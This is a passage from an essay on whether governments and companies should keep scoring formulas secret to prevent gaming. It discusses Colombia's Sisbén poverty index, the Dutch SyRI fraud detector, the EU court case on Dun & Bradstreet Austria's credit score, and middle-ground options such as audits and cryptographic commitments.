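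In 2011, fewer people had a Sisbén III score below 50 than official measures counted as poor, but by 2014 more did. People could have learned to game the score, but families could also have been choosing when to be interviewed. Lopez (2020), in *Experimenting with Poverty*, reports that many people refused interviews because they feared their score would change. A family that has become better off can refuse a new interview and keep an old score that was accurate when it was given. Keeping the formula secret doesn't prevent this.

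### What Sisbén IV discloses

In his report for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, Lopez explains that Sisbén IV measures a household's living conditions and predicts its capacity to earn income. The system puts each household into one of four groups, from A to D. Anyone who has had an interview knows the questions, and the National Planning Department has explained what the score is meant to predict. But when Karisma asked which studies supported the choice of variables and how the department measured them, the department refused to answer.

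It gave two reasons. Disclosure could lead people to falsify their registered information, and it could endanger the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability". The first is the usual gaming argument, and the fraud under Sisbén I supports it to some extent. The second seems exaggerated, since even that fraud cost only about 7% of one part of the budget. Fundación Karisma (2025) reports that the formula is still secret.

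It is unclear whether Sisbén IV uses machine learning. The planning department (DNP) describes it as a hybrid model that uses relevant variables to approximate income capacity or living standards. Lopez calls it a black box but does not consider it a sophisticated technology. Neither description covers how the department set the weights, and an ordinary regression could produce such a score.

Lopez objects that the score relies on predicted rather than verified income, so a family can lose benefits because people like them usually earn more. He also objects that the state learns a lot about poor people while they learn little about the score. A family that refuses to answer the questions is excluded. The planning department also intended to check answers against at least 34 public and private databases, including tax, pension and credit records.

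These checks make lying riskier, and they would work even if the formula were public. But they will catch formal employees more easily than informal workers, who made up 47% of all workers in 2019. They also make mistakes. In an earlier check, the department put 653,000 cases under verification because other records suggested that the people had high incomes or were dead. Some of them may have been cheating, but a database can also confuse two people or fail to record that someone has lost a job.

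Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy harms people who are scored wrongly. Universidad de los Andes used a 2023 survey to estimate that between 69% and 71% of the poor were not receiving Renta Ciudadana, a cash transfer. That figure does not measure the harm from a secret formula, since mothers seeking help from an earlier transfer programme mostly complained of unclear enrolment, complicated procedures and the cost of a lost day's work. Fundación Karisma's *El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022) describes confusion among people who had been classified.

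Since Sisbén II, people have been able to look up their score and ask for corrections to their data. A woman can correct a record that wrongly says she owns a washing machine, but if her data are right and the formula overestimates what someone like her can earn, she has no way to show it. Privacy International reports that the UN's expert on extreme poverty urged Colombia not to let the classification lead to automatic exclusion. Avoiding automatic exclusion would help her even if the formula stayed secret.

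### The Dutch fraud detector

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from bodies such as municipalities and the tax office to flag people who might be worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The government refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, partly because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour.

That worry had some basis. In a Dutch project from 2005 that preceded SyRI, investigators used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on benefits in 65 municipalities. Someone who falsely claimed to live at an address could have passed that check by leaving a tap running.

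The Hague District Court (2020) nevertheless ruled against the state on 5 February 2020. It held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and privacy. The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared the legislation had no binding effect.

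Under the judgment, a government could still argue for keeping a fraud model secret, but it would have to explain why disclosure would do harm and offer some other way to check the model. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the law provided neither insight into the model nor enough other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

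The people SyRI flagged were also poorly placed to report problems with it, because the government did not notify them individually, although they could ask whether they were on the register of risk reports. Most of the projects that the investigation teams completed between 2008 and 2014 targeted particular neighbourhoods, though only some of the projects used SyRI or its precursors. Without seeing the model, outsiders had no good way to check whether it was unfair to residents of those neighbourhoods.

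### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

An Austrian woman known in court papers as CK could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because a credit-scoring company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her a poor risk. The company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to say more, citing trade secrets. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her own value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

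In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave her a more limited right to an explanation. When a decision is fully automated, EU data protection law entitles the person to learn the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

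If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. According to datenschutz notizen, Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The ruling does not allow national law to impose such a blanket exclusion.

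CK's case was about competitors copying the score, so it does not settle how courts should treat a claim that applicants would game it. EU law also lets governments legislate to restrict the right of access where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to detect crime. The operator of a fraud detector may therefore be able to keep more secret than a credit-scoring company can. But the procedure for trade secrets would suit gaming claims well, because a judge who can see the formula is better placed than CK to decide whether disclosing it would do harm.

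### How much agencies can safely disclose

Cofone and Strandburg want to test claims about gaming against a model's error rates. Gaming adds false positives, which are decisions that give someone a benefit she should not have. If an agency already tolerates many false positives but says it must keep the model secret to prevent gaming, they would suspect that it has another motive.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that very accurate models are usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could require five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, which few uncommitted people would endure for the sake of a job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it is also a poor sign of commitment. For very inaccurate models, they think gaming hardly matters, because a person who changes her data is as likely to be correcting a mistake as creating one. Gaming is therefore mainly a concern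 for models of middling accuracy. They accept that a secret, gameable model is sometimes the best choice because a better one would be too difficult or expensive.

Their argument about accurate models is less convincing when someone other than the person scored supplies the data. A model's accuracy before disclosure does not show how hard its inputs are to falsify. A family's schooling may predict its poverty very well as long as nobody has a reason to falsify it, but a clerk can change the recorded schooling of 45,000 people without changing anyone's education.

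Agencies can still disclose a lot without helping anyone cheat. Cofone and Strandburg would always require error rates and the distribution of decisions across social groups. Colombia's planning department could estimate error rates by applying Sisbén IV to a household survey that records income in detail. Suppose it found that the score wrongly excluded 15% of poor families in cities and 30% in the countryside. Karisma could demand a better model, and a mayor would still not know which answers to change. Cofone and Strandburg would treat an agency's failure to produce such figures as a warning sign.

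### The best case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for fraud detectors. Cofone and Strandburg quote Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who doubt that transparency alone can make automated decisions accountable and say that the rules for choosing tax audits may need to be partly opaque. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a gang's hideout. Entering it is an excellent sign of membership, but once the gang learns that the police are watching, it can move. Fraudsters can likewise change many of the signs of fraud and still commit it.

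Disclosing the formula for a poverty score also does little to encourage improvement, whereas disclosing one for a credit score can. Without lying, a family can lower its Sisbén score only by becoming poorer, for example by turning down work. Disclosing the weights would therefore encourage lying or harmful changes, although it would also help people expose mistakes in the formula. When the budget is fixed, each family that cheats its way in may displace a poorer one.

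These are good reasons to hide the weights of some models, but only if the operator can hide them from the people who would use them to game the score. A municipality that has 10,000 families' answers and exact scores can recover the weights of a simple formula with an ordinary regression. It would learn much less if a central office calculated the scores and returned only a letter from A to D, though thousands of letters would still reveal a good deal. In Colombia, keeping the formula from the public would have done little to prevent gaming while municipal officials had it.

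### Between secrecy and publication

The Federal Reserve now publishes its stress-test models in full, but an agency that fears gaming has several other options. They differ in what they reveal to someone who wants to cheat.

An agency can publish a model's inputs without their weights. For Sisbén, this would tell families little they don't learn from the interview. Most can already guess that reporting a refrigerator won't help them, but they can't tell whether hiding it would be enough to qualify. For SyRI, a list of the exact indicators would have helped cheats far more, because someone who knows that investigators check water use can run the tap without knowing how heavily the model weights it.

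Individual explanations of the kind CK won show how the model treats one person. If the company tells her that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she can wait or lie about how long she has lived there. People can also pool their explanations and scores. If a score is a constant plus a weighted sum of ten inputs, eleven people who share their exact inputs and scores can usually work out the constant and all ten weights. Rounding the scores or giving only the main reasons makes this harder, but it also makes errors harder for people to notice.

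Giving an auditor full access to the model gives cheats no information unless the auditor leaks it. The auditor can test the model on invented families and look for groups it treats badly. But the public has to trust the auditor, who may not think to test the unusual circumstances in which a particular family would have spotted a mistake. An auditor who saw only the formula would also have missed the fraud in Sisbén I, because the formula was working as intended and finding the 45,000 people with matching answers required the records.

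With delayed publication, the agency discloses a formula after replacing it. Researchers can then check past decisions, and people who were wrongly refused may be able to seek compensation, though the help comes late. Cheats learn whatever the new formula has in common with the old one, which is consistent with the formal results on people who respond to past rules. Colombia could publish the weights of Sisbén III fairly safely if Sisbén IV weights its variables very differently, but only the planning department knows whether it does.

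Finally, an agency can prove that it is following a fixed rule without showing the rule. Kroll and colleagues proposed this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before making any decisions, the agency combines its formula with a long random number and publishes a short code calculated from the two:

commitment = H(formula, random number)

Anyone can calculate the function H, but nobody can feasibly reverse it. Finding a different formula that gives the same code is also practically impossible, so the agency cannot change its formula later without being caught. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely formulas and checking whether the code matches. The agency can later show the formula and the number to a judge. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show a family that its score came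 from the committed formula.

A cheat could learn nothing about the weights from the commitment and the proof beyond what the scores already reveal. They would stop an agency from secretly using a more favorable formula for a politician's supporters, but they would not show that the formula is fair or the data true. In Sisbén I, most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so such a proof would have certified those 45,000 people as correctly scored.
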